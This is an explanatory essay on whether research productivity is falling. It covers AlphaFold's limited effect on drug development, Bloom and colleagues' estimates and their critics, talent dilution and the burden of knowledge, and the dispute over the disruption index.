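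AI agents also seem to depend on the data. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents can predict protein structures on their own. According to an automatically generated summary of the paper, the agents did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

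### What it did for drug development

AlphaFold 2 changed structural biology quickly. In 2022, groups that built on it greatly improved predictions of how several proteins fit together in a complex. The public database of AlphaFold predictions has since gained almost two million complexes. In 2024, however, the organisers of CASP, the field's blind prediction contest, saw signs of a plateau, and they now tell experimenters to send only structures that AlphaFold 3 predicts poorly.

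People asked AlQuraishi about drugs more than about anything else, and he answered in 2020 that AlphaFold would probably change little in the short term. Finding the shape of a drug target is an early step, and most of the cost comes later, in testing on animals and patients. He has been right so far, going by IQVIA's figures for 2025, which show that success rates have not changed and development has slowed.

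Those figures can't rule out a benefit, because most drugs now in late trials began as projects before 2020. But the time saved looks modest. Minikel and colleagues found an average of 21 years between a genetic discovery and an approved drug, so if AlphaFold removed a year of crystal-growing, it would shorten the wait by about 5%. It could do more by making new kinds of project possible or by helping chemists design better molecules.

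To design a drug, chemists need to know how a protein holds it, often to within an ångström. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures without the drug. Later systems also model the drug, but CASP's organisers found in 2024 that these predictions were often less accurate than experiments. AlQuraishi had expected structure prediction to help more with medicines that are themselves proteins, such as antibodies, because designing them requires less precision. However, CASP's call for targets for the 2026 contest describes antibodies bound to their targets as "a major failure area" for deep learning.

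The problem here is again a lack of data. The public archive has few examples of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, while drug companies have many that they keep secret. A group of companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart of AlphaFold 3, on more than 20,000 of their own structures, and it performed much better than models trained on public data. This account comes from IRIB News' *هوش مصنوعی با دادههای محرمانه، سرعت کشف دارو را افزایش میدهد*, which summarises an article in *Nature*. Although second-hand, it comes closer than the RNA results to isolating the effect of data, because the companies started from an existing design and added structures. The British government is funding a project called OpenBind to measure thousands more of these structures and publish them.

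## Are ideas getting harder to find?

Drug research, fusion and protein science each slowed down for reasons of their own. Some economists also suspect a general cause, that every field finds its easy ideas first and has to work harder for each later one. The main evidence is a 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues in the *American Economic Review*. They divided progress by the effective number of researchers for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy, and found that research productivity had fallen steeply almost everywhere.

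### The chip calculation

Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is chips, where growth held steady at 35% a year while research effort rose 18-fold. They measured that effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 chip-equipment makers worldwide and converting it into effective researchers.

If research effort in 1971 is set at 1, research productivity was 35 ÷ 1 = 35. By 2014 effort had reached 18, so productivity was 35 ÷ 18, or about 1.9. It fell by an average of 6.8% a year over those 43 years, halving about every ten years. Chip companies therefore had to double their research about every ten years just to keep transistor counts doubling every two years.

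How far research productivity fell depends on which research is counted. Semiconductors accounted for 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8% by 2010, so much of its later research probably had little to do with transistor counts. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that were for semiconductors, research effort rose 8-fold instead of 18-fold. If only Intel's research is counted, productivity fell 347-fold, but this mostly reflects the company's growth from 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

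The blog Nintil reworked the case using only companies that make chips or chip-making equipment, not those that mainly design chips. Research spending at the included companies rose 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or about 8-fold after dividing by wages. Adjusting for inflation instead of wages gave almost the same result. Nintil had set out to find weaknesses in the case, but concluded that no plausible choice of companies makes research productivity constant.

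### Crops, medicine, companies and the whole economy

For crops, progress is the percentage growth in harvest per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5% a year on average. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better seeds rose 23-fold for corn and soybeans, 11-fold for cotton and 6-fold for wheat. Research that also includes pesticides and other crop protection grew much less, and by this broader measure cotton research became more productive.

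Bloom and colleagues measure progress against a disease by the years of life saved as its death rate falls. They multiply the share of deaths the disease causes by the years of life lost per death and by the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes 20% of deaths, ten years of life are lost per death, and the death rate falls by 5%, the gain is 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people.

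"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research on each disease by counting scientific publications, or only those about clinical trials, because good spending figures were not available. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. However, cancer research had become more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. The trial counts come from a keyword search that Durvasula and colleagues found unreliable.

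"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also compared companies' research spending with growth in their sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. Among the 469 companies with sales data over three decades, research productivity rose at only 12%. This is weaker evidence than the chip case, because companies tend to grow quickly when young and slow down as they age, whatever happens to their research. The main sample also excluded decades in which a company shrank. Including those decades, with growth counted as 1% a year, changed the annual fall in research productivity only from 11.1% to 10.3%.

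Research productivity could fall in every field without falling overall if new fields kept replacing old ones, so Bloom and colleagues also examined the whole economy. They used total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of that fall comes from the extra effort, and slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. According to Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to companies in Germany and China and got a similar result.

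These are the yearly changes in research productivity, with the time it takes to halve in brackets:

| Case | Period | Main count of research | Alternative count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% (13 years) | |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% (10 years) | −4.8% (14.5 years) |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9% (7 years) | −6.2% (11 years) |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3% (9 years) | −4.4% (16 years) |
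| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4% (21 years) | +1.3% |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1% (11 years) | −3.3% (21 years) |
| New drug approvals | 1970–2015 | −3.5% (20 years) | |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | −5.1% (14 years) | −0.6% (116 years) |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −10.1% (7 years) | −6.8% (10 years) |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −7.2% (10 years) | −3.7% (19 years) |
| Companies: sales | 3 decades | −11.1% (6 years) | |
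| Companies: stock-market value | 3 decades | −9.2% (8 years) | |
| Companies: employment | 3 decades | −14.5% (5 years) | |
| Companies: sales per worker | 3 decades | −4.5% (15 years) | |

For chips, the alternative count includes only semiconductor research. For crops, it adds research on crop protection, and for diseases, it covers all publications instead of only trials. The paper's tables give slightly different values for two of the cancer figures, and the values used here are consistent with the total declines it reports. The drug figure shows a slower decline than Eroom's law partly because dividing spending by wages removes the effect of rising pay.

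### How growth stays steady while research gets harder

Bloom and colleagues explain these results with a model from earlier work by Jones and others:

**growth rate of A = α × S ÷ A^β**

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, S is the effective number of researchers, and α is a constant. The exponent β determines how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. If β is zero, the same number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever, which is the assumption the paper tests. If β is greater than zero, each doubling of A multiplies the research effort needed for the next 1% improvement by 2^β.

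"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates β by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which A grows. For chips this is 7 ÷ 35 = 0.2, so each doubling of the transistor count takes about 15% more research effort than the last. For the whole economy β is 3.4, so after TFP doubles, each further 1% gain takes about ten times as much effort.

By this measure, ideas run out unusually slowly in chips, even though research productivity fell quickly. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, and needing 15% more research effort for each doubling than for the last compounds to roughly the 18-fold rise in effort. Companies kept paying for the extra research because demand for better chips was growing so fast.

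In the model, growth stays steady as long as research effort grows at β times the growth rate of technology. For chips, that means effort must grow about 7% a year. If chip companies had stopped adding researchers, progress would have slowed gradually. After ten years, growth would have fallen from 35% to about 21% a year, and transistor counts would have doubled every three and a half years.

The model does not explain why research gets harder. Nintil points out that the next experiment may be more complex than the last, but researchers also have better tools, and it is not obvious why difficulty should grow faster than the tools improve. Since β is calculated from the fall in research productivity, it also includes the effects of every other cause of that fall, such as stricter trial rules.

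### Is percentage growth a fair measure of ideas?

In most of these calculations, an idea is whatever raises the level of technology by a fixed percentage. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asked why that should be the benchmark. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, calculated how much this choice matters for chips. A year's progress added over a million times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, then 18 times as many researchers produced over a million times as many ideas, and research productivity rose about 64,000-fold. Under the fixed-percentage definition, the same data give an 18-fold fall.

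Bloom and colleagues concede that ideas have no natural unit, and that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Guzey and colleagues accept that this narrower question doesn't depend on how one defines an idea. They object mainly to the broader claim that original ideas are becoming more expensive to find, which Bloom and colleagues repeated in a business magazine.

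Guzey and colleagues also complain that Bloom and colleagues change their definition between cases. Crop yields and life expectancy have both risen in a straight line, but Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth for crops and years gained for life expectancy. The inconsistency is real, but it makes little difference to the result. If corn yields rise in a straight line, the yearly gain in bushels per acre stays about the same while seed research has grown 23-fold, so research productivity falls 23-fold instead of 52-fold. Bloom and colleagues make a related argument in their reply, which Guzey and colleagues print with their essay. They argue that if even straight-line growth takes exponentially more research, exponential growth must be getting harder to achieve.

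Switching from percentages to absolute amounts therefore reverses the finding for chips but not for crops. The estimates for medicine already use absolute amounts. Guzey and colleagues find that medical research productivity rose slightly, 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006, by assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. That may be true, since the risk of dying climbs steeply with age, but an economist who can freely choose how ideas translate into results can find rising or falling productivity in any field.

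The critics' strongest point is that if a measure is chosen because it makes past progress look steady, research productivity has to fall whenever effort rises, whatever the actual pace of progress. This is a good reason to distrust the word "ideas" in the paper's title, but it doesn't affect the practical finding that keeping up the old pace took far more research.

### Disputed numbers

The result for the whole economy depends on TFP, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had roughly doubled. TFP also misses most of the value of free services like Wikipedia.

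These examples show that TFP is a poor guide to progress in a single decade or country. But even if true progress in the 2000s was five times the measured figure, research productivity would still have fallen about eightfold, rather than 41-fold.

Guzey and colleagues also tried to reverse the chip result with four assumptions, each of which reduces the rise in effort:

| Assumption | Rise in effort since 1971 |
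|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues' main figure | 18-fold |
| Leave out research on things other than semiconductors | 8-fold |
| Half of the remaining research now concerns other products, such as solar cells | 4-fold |
| Researchers are less talented and produce a quarter as many ideas each | None |
| Companies have become old and slow, which doubles the work per idea | Halved |

They call this a hypothetical exercise and think it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. The first assumption reproduces Bloom and colleagues' own lower estimate, and the second is a guess. The last two are rival explanations of the fall, in which researchers or companies got worse while ideas stayed as easy to find. Neither would make the measured research effort wrong, and a chip company would still have to spend far more on each doubling.

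### Two studies of US companies

Bloom and colleagues infer research productivity from growth rather than observing ideas directly. If a good invention fails to raise output, their method counts it as a lack of ideas. The magazine Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy. Yields would stall, and seed research would appear to have become less productive.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tried to count ideas more directly, using patents. Their paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, first appeared in 2025 as a US Census Bureau working paper. They linked all US companies to their patents over about 45 years, then looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth.

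Fort and colleagues found that patents per unit of research had risen on average. When a company increased its research by a given percentage, its patents rose by at least as large a percentage as before. Companies whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. Growth unrelated to patents declined.

According to Asterisk, the 2025 version found that the average company's ratio of patents to research spending rose about 50% from 1977, although the ratio varied too much for the economists to be sure it had risen at all. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, roughly tripled per research dollar. This method correctly identifies the telephone and the typewriter as breakthroughs. But investors valued the average new patent less than before, judging by how far share prices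 moved when companies received one.

The magazine concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding inventions, and cites evidence that less productive companies have taken market share from more productive ones. That could explain why growth slowed while patenting did not. But patent counts may overstate invention, because companies may have become more willing to patent small improvements or to split one invention into several patents. The breakthrough measure is partial evidence against this, while the falling share-price value of patents is evidence for it. Bloom and colleagues also cite earlier work that found patents per research dollar falling, so the trend seems to depend on the period and the method of counting.

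The two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues relate the growth of a company's productivity to the growth of its patenting, not to the number of patents it takes out. If that relationship is causal, a company must take out more patents every year to keep its productivity growing at the same rate. Unless patents per research dollar rise fast enough, it must also spend more on research every year, which is close to what Bloom and colleagues found.

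The other study, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), is also a Census Bureau working paper. It uses the Bureau's detailed manufacturing records from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much TFP rises when research rises by 1%, and how much an extra unit of research returns. Both rose sharply, yet productivity growth across the economy had stagnated. The researchers concluded that research results must be going out of date faster, and found evidence that rivalry between companies' technologies had increased sharply.

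Suppose two companies take turns, year by year, developing a better machine that makes the other's worthless. Each earns a good return on its research, but much of that return comes from taking the other's customers. Bloom and colleagues measure what an industry gains from all its research, so they would find low research productivity where *The Rising Returns to R&D* finds high returns, and both could be right. Bloom and colleagues themselves suggest that established companies may be doing more "defensive" research to protect their position, which would lower research productivity without any shortage of ideas.

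### What the debate implies about ability

None of these studies measures researcher ability. They count researchers, publications or money, and Bloom and colleagues use pay to adjust for talent. Guzey and colleagues doubt that adjustment. In 1976 Steve Wozniak, who went on to co-found Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, when the average man with a degree earned $20,516. Bloom and colleagues' method would count him as about 1.2 effective researchers.

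A decline in talent could greatly reduce the number of ideas per researcher. In their chip exercise, Guzey and colleagues assume that the typical chip researcher fell from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75% as the most talented people moved into software. They estimate the effect from studies that followed mathematically gifted young Americans for decades. Those in the top 0.25% were 6 to 18 times as likely to earn a patent, earn a science doctorate or publish scientific work as those who only just made the top 1%. From this, they conservatively estimate a fourfold drop in ideas per researcher. But the odds of earning one patent don't measure how many ideas a person has, and Guzey and colleagues have no measurements showing that chip researchers became less able.

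The model does allow a rough estimate of the effect of greater research ability. In the model, a permanent, one-time doubling of every researcher's ability to produce ideas is the same as doubling the number of researchers. Growth would double at first, then drift back to its old rate as research got harder, but the field would stay permanently ahead of where it would have been. The lead would be about ten years for chips and about 13 for the whole economy, the same as the halving times in the table.

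That estimate assumes that one more capable researcher is worth two ordinary ones. Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers because they think ordinary ones cannot solve alignment, but the model does not include problems that ordinary researchers cannot solve.

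## Longer training and a thinner spread of talent

One possible explanation for the fall in research productivity is that each generation of researchers has more to learn before it can contribute. Another is that research took in less able people as it grew.

### More to learn before starting

The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who worked with Bloom) set out the first idea in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). Knowledge accumulates as technology advances, so newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower area, which limits what they can do alone and makes them rely more on teams. Progress per person then falls even if every generation is as clever as the last.

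Specialisation could reduce research output per person much more than longer training does, as some invented numbers illustrate. If researchers retire at 65 and start at 30 instead of 25, they lose five of 40 working years, or an eighth of their output. That is far less than the 18-fold fall in research productivity for chips. Now suppose a project needs three kinds of expertise, which one person used to have and three people now share. If they can split the work cleanly, they finish in a third of the time and output per head stays the same. But if the hard part is seeing how the three kinds of knowledge fit together, three people may take as long as one did, and output per head falls by two-thirds.

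In an earlier version of the paper, Jones (2005) drew six predictions from a formal model, and data on individual inventors were consistent with all six. He adds that the model can explain why doctorates have become longer and why academics collaborate more.

Scientists have become older. The average recipient of a grant from the US National Institutes of Health was 39 in 1981 and 51 in 2008, and the average member of an American chemistry department was 37 in 1960 and 53 in 2015. These figures only weakly support Jones, because the average age rises when older scientists stay on as well as when young ones start late. Since 1994, American universities have been unable to force professors to retire at a set age.

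One objection is that researchers do not need to learn everything their predecessors knew, because a new method can make old knowledge unnecessary. For example, DeepMind's machine learning specialists beat groups that had worked on proteins for decades, though they did it as a team, as Jones predicts.

Doctorates could also be getting longer because universities want cheap laboratory staff, and teams could be growing because equipment is expensive. *against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares research to a car that burns more fuel without going faster, which could be because of a hill, a rough road or a worn engine.

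Jones can reply that a single mechanism explains patterns that would otherwise need separate explanations. That is an advantage, but it does not show how much of the fall in research productivity the mechanism caused.

### Ten strong researchers and ninety weaker ones

The other explanation is dilution. If the ablest people enter research first, a growing field has to recruit weaker ones, and output per head falls even though ideas are as easy to find as ever. In this invented example, a field grows from ten researchers to a hundred:

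| Group | Researchers | Ideas per person each year | Total ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original researchers | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Newcomers | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Whole field | 100 | 2.8 | 280 |

Total output rises from 100 to 280 while the average falls from 10 to 2.8. Someone who saw only the average would think ideas had become more than three times as hard to find, even though the original ten together still have 100 ideas a year.

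Adjusting for pay may not correct the mistake. Suppose pay is proportional to ideas, so the ten original researchers earn $100,000 each and the 90 newcomers earn $20,000 each. The field spends $2.8 million. Dividing that by the average wage of $28,000 gives 100 effective researchers, the same as the head count. Dividing by the original researchers' wage of $100,000 gives 28 effective researchers, each of whom still has ten ideas a year.

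Lorenz Ekerdt of the US Census Bureau and Kai-Jie Wu of Penn State make this criticism of Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (2024). Bloom and colleagues' count of effective researchers has grown about as fast as a plain head count since 1960.

### Estimating the fall in ability

Nobody has tested the ability of American researchers consistently since 1960, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from pay. They define researchers as people in scientific, engineering and related jobs who said in a national survey of graduates that they mainly do research or development. They then apply the share of researchers in each occupation to census data going back to 1960.

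By 2017 the United States had about six times as many researchers, and their share of the labour force had risen from 0.6% to 1.4%. Most of the growth came from the increase in college graduates, from about 10% of the labour force to 37%, but the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6% to about 3.7%.

In Ekerdt and Wu's model, people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research, given what they could earn and how much they value each kind of work. Two patterns in pay indicate how able the people on the borderline are:

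- **The spread of earnings.** If colleges admit weaker students as they expand, graduates' earnings should become more unequal. They did, both for researchers and for other graduates.
- **People who change jobs.** Someone who leaves research was probably close to not choosing it at all. About a quarter of researchers left between one round of the survey and the next, and they had earned roughly 8% less than those who stayed. This suggests that borderline researchers are somewhat weaker than average.

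From these patterns, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. In an updated appendix (2026), they put the fall at 52.6% by 2021. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college. A smaller share of graduates chose research over other graduate jobs, which slightly raised the average because those on the borderline were weaker.

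Economic growth did not speed up as the number of researchers rose sixfold, so measured output per researcher fell about sixfold. If average ability halved, research effort adjusted for ability grew only threefold. Lower average ability would then explain a factor of two in the sixfold fall, or nearly 40% of it on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural scale for factors that multiply.

A second calculation attributes a slightly larger share of the fall to selection. It uses the exponent β from the growth model in the previous section, which measures how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. In slides from January 2025, Ekerdt and Wu give figures equivalent to a β of 1.72 for the whole economy if selection is ignored and 0.93 if it is counted, which implies that selection accounts for 46% of the fall. With selection counted, each further 1% gain takes about 1.9 times as much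 effort after technology doubles, instead of 3.3 times. Both calculations leave more than half of the fall to other causes.

The dilution of talent stops when research stops taking a growing share of workers, whereas the burden of knowledge keeps increasing. Accounting for dilution therefore raises Ekerdt and Wu's predicted long-run growth rate from 0.58% to 1.08% a year.

### Can pay reveal ability?

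The estimate depends on the assumption that selection caused all of the growth in pay inequality among graduates. That is doubtful because pay also became more unequal among workers without degrees, though by less. Ekerdt and Wu's sensitivity figures imply that if a tenth of the growth among graduates had another cause, the estimated fall in ability would shrink from about 53% to about 45%.

Ekerdt and Wu defend their model by citing Carneiro and Lee, who estimated that graduates' pay advantage would have been around 30% higher if the average graduate's ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's own model gives 32%. They also checked whether earnings had spread out only because older researchers were still earning money from past inventions, but earnings spread out by a similar amount among researchers under 35.

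Test scores provide evidence that does not depend on pay. Young Americans in two surveys, which began in 1979 and 1997, took the same kind of aptitude test. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey, but other workers' scores showed no such change. The burden of knowledge cannot easily explain this, because participants took the test before any research training. Ekerdt and Wu also cite a Danish study that found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when a 2002 reform increased the number of places.

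Patent data are harder to interpret. Among inventors who received patents in the same year, those whose first patent came in the 1990s got about 13% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. The gap was about 30% for inventors who started in the 2000s and 43% for those who started in the 2010s. Adjusting for the type of technology and the number of co-inventors barely changed these gaps.

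But newcomers also have less experience. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the same gap would appear without any loss of talent if today's inventors need longer to become productive, as Jones argues. It could also appear if weaker inventors leave the profession sooner, so that the remaining veterans are better on average than newcomers. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that more able authors have longer publishing careers, so young researchers are less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu look only at each inventor's first ten years, which reduces both problems but does not remove them.

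Immigration could have offset the decline, since the foreign-born share of the American labour force rose from about 6% in 1970 to 18% in 2021. Ekerdt and Wu tried an extreme case in which all differences in pay and in the share doing research between immigrants and other workers reflect ability. Average ability still fell by 31.7% over those years, compared with 37.6% in their standard version. They regard this case as implausible because it puts the average immigrant's research ability at the 95th percentile of American-born workers.

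Even if the estimate is accurate for pay, it may not hold for ideas, because employers also pay for many other skills. If ideas are more concentrated among a few people than pay is, dilution could have reduced ideas per head by more than half. The model also holds the population's ability fixed, so it leaves out any improvement from better schooling.

### What the slow fields say about abler people

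If dilution explains much of the decline in output per head, the record of slow fields is weaker evidence against raising ability than it first seems, because output per head can collapse in a field where abler people would have helped a great deal. In the invented example, adding just 18 people as good as the original ten would have matched the output of the ninety newcomers and kept the field's average at 10.

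The number of top researchers probably grew far less than the total number of researchers, which rose sixfold. The American labour force grew only about 2.6-fold, and a smaller share of graduates went into research. If the most able Americans already went to college in 1960, and have since chosen research about as often as other graduates, only about 1.7 times as many of them do research now as did then. This figure is rough, because many able people, especially women and the poor, could not go to college in 1960, and some of their counterparts today do research.

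Not all of the ablest people were in research to begin with. Ekerdt and Wu estimate a correlation of 0.96 between ability in research and ability in other graduate jobs, so people who would make excellent researchers would usually do well elsewhere too. A field that pays enough could therefore recruit more top people without raising anyone's ability.

The burden of knowledge is another reason to expect ability to matter, mainly if ability lets people master more rather than just learn faster. A researcher who learns in three years what takes others six gains only three extra years of work. One who can master three fields might do alone what now takes a team, and might see connections that no one on the team would.

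Neither explanation accounts for drug research. Spreading talent more thinly lowers average output per researcher, but each newcomer still adds something. Total output should therefore rise, but annual drug approvals barely rose for decades. Halving the ability of drug researchers would explain only a factor of two in the roughly 40-fold fall in research productivity, adjusted for wages. Unless the newcomers contributed almost nothing, something other than their ability held approvals down.

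## Funding rules and dominant scientists

A field with many able researchers can still waste their talent, for example when established scientists discourage newcomers or funders prefer safe projects. The clearest evidence comes from American medical research, where economists can use grant and publication records to follow individual scientists for decades.

### After a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth is accepted mainly because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died at the height of their careers, tracked the papers later published in their subfields, and compared them with papers in similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

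After a star scientist died, their collaborators published far less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the star published 8% more on average, and many were new to the subfield. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The three economists concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader.

A subfield's poor performance does not cause its scientists to die, so this comparison is cleaner than most in the study of science. But the effect is modest. Outsiders wrote 8% more papers a year after the deaths, and the drop in the collaborators' papers cancelled at least part of that gain. The deaths seem to have changed what people worked on more than how much they produced. The evidence that the new work was better rests on citations, which measure attention rather than quality.

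DeepMind's team also entered protein structure prediction as outsiders, but CASP's blind test meant they didn't have to win over the established groups. In a field without such a test, a newcomer has to persuade reviewers, some of whom built their careers on the older approach.

### Crowded fields

Old ideas may also survive without anyone defending them. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that the sheer number of new papers is enough to keep old ideas dominant. *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an essay by an immunologist with over 50 years in the field, says the number of papers has grown about 16-fold over half a century in most disciplines. If a scientist reads 200 papers a year and her field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 32,000, the share she reads falls from 10% to 0.6%. She will probably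 rely on the famous papers that everyone cites, and a good new paper may never get enough readers for its value to become clear.

Chu and Evans analysed 90 million papers to see how citations changed as fields grew. In years when a field published more, a bigger share of its citations went to papers that were already highly cited. The list of most-cited papers changed less, and new papers became less likely ever to join it.

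This argument is weakened by the fact that fields usually get older as they get bigger. If a field's best ideas came early, citations would pile up on the early papers in much the same way, whether or not crowding did any harm. But if crowding is the cause, there is reason to expect less from hiring than the dilution of talent alone would suggest, because each extra researcher also makes everyone else's good work harder to notice.

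Ageing may have a similar effect. *Why science is becoming less innovative*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a study by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and others, who followed 12.5 million scientists publishing between 1960 and 2020 and found that they produced less disruptive work as they got older. American universities lost the power to make academics retire at a set age in 1994, while British universities could make them retire at 65 until 2011. After the American change, the papers that American academics cited became older relative to those that British academics cited. This is a reasonable natural experiment for reading habits, but it doesn't show that American academics made less progress.

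### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Both of these studies rely partly on a measure of "disruptiveness" that has become the subject of a bitter dispute. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, set out the claim that *Nature* published in 2023. They used an index called CD, for consolidation and disruption. For each paper, it takes the later papers that cite either it or the works in its reference list, usually over five years:

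**CD = (I − J) ÷ (I + J + K)**

I is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, J is the number that cite both, and K is the number that cite its references but not the new paper. If 40 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 50 cite only its references, the score is (40 − 10) ÷ 100 = 0.3. A score of 1 means the new paper has replaced its predecessors, since all the later papers cite it and none of its references. A score of −1 means all the later papers cite both.

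Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because later biologists no longer needed the rival models it replaced. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, because it made the theorems it used more valuable. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes, so a low score does not mean a paper is unimportant.

Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers and 3.5 million patents. The average for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010. In the social sciences, it fell from 0.52 to 0.04. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant each year. If the index is right, the number of breakthroughs per year held steady, much like drug approvals, while the number of scientists and ordinary papers grew enormously.

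A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, since J and K are both zero. Older database entries are more likely to lack references that the papers actually contained. In an invented example, if 30% of one year's papers have no recorded references and the rest average 0.05, the year's average is about 0.34. If the share without recorded references later falls to 4%, the average drops to about 0.09, even though scientists are working the same way as before.

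Holst, Algaba and colleagues made this case in *Nature* in August 2026. According to The Economist, they counted about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents that received the maximum score in the original analysis. They checked random samples of a hundred and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

Vincent Ginis, who led the work, said in a statement from his university, VUB in Brussels, that almost the entire decline disappears after correction. According to the critique's more cautious title, data errors "can partially drive" the decline. Ginis also said the correction does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

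*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023), by Macher, Rutzer and Weder, points out a related problem with patent data. The records began in 1976 and left out citations to older patents, so a patent from 1980 seemed to cite few predecessors. When the three economists restored the earlier patents, the average disruptiveness score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, and by 2005 it had fallen only to 0.04.

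Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) raise an objection that would hold even if the databases were perfect. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, they argue that longer reference lists push the score towards zero. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As authors cite more, K grows, because more papers cite any given older work for unrelated reasons. In the example above, raising K from 50 to 150 lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.15.

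Petersen and his co-authors tested this on 18,644 articles that the journal *PNAS* published between 2011 and 2015. Some appeared in a longer online format with 39% more references but similar numbers of authors and citations. The longer articles' disruptiveness scores were slightly closer to zero, and their longer reference lists accounted for the whole difference. The gap was small, and five years of articles from one journal are not enough to tell how much of the decline since 1945 has the same cause. In a larger sample of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015, the researchers found trends no bigger than noise, with a slight rise in disruptiveness after 2005.

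Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied to an early version of the Holst critique by running the critics' statistical model, which adjusts for papers without references. The average disruptiveness score of papers still fell by a statistically significant 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. Park and colleagues compare this drop with the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

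They also looked up the critics' hundred sampled papers in Web of Science, the commercial database behind their main result. It contained 48 and had the references for 45. They say the errors are mostly in SciSciNet, the free database the critics used. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, adds that one in five works in the critics' sample is an editorial, an obituary, a children's book or something else that isn't research.

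The two sides' numbers are closer than their press releases:

| Source | Works | Period | Fall in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, original | Papers, physical sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.36 |
| Park and colleagues, original | Papers, social sciences | 1945–2010 | 0.48 |
| Park and colleagues, critics' model | All papers | 1945–2010 | 0.08 |
| Petersen and colleagues | Papers in 1,000 large journals | 1995–2015 | Almost none |
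| Park and colleagues, original | Patents, drugs and medicine | 1980–2010 | 0.35 |
| Park and colleagues, critics' model | All patents | 1980–2010 | 0.16 |
| Macher, Rutzer and Weder | All patents | 1980–2005 | 0.05 |

The original team defends a decline for papers that is less than a quarter of the one it first reported for the physical sciences. Its model also adjusts for longer reference lists and larger teams, so missing references do not explain the whole difference. The comparison with Nobel winners is also less impressive than it sounds. Petersen and colleagues show that most papers score very close to zero, so a small shift in score moves a paper past many others.

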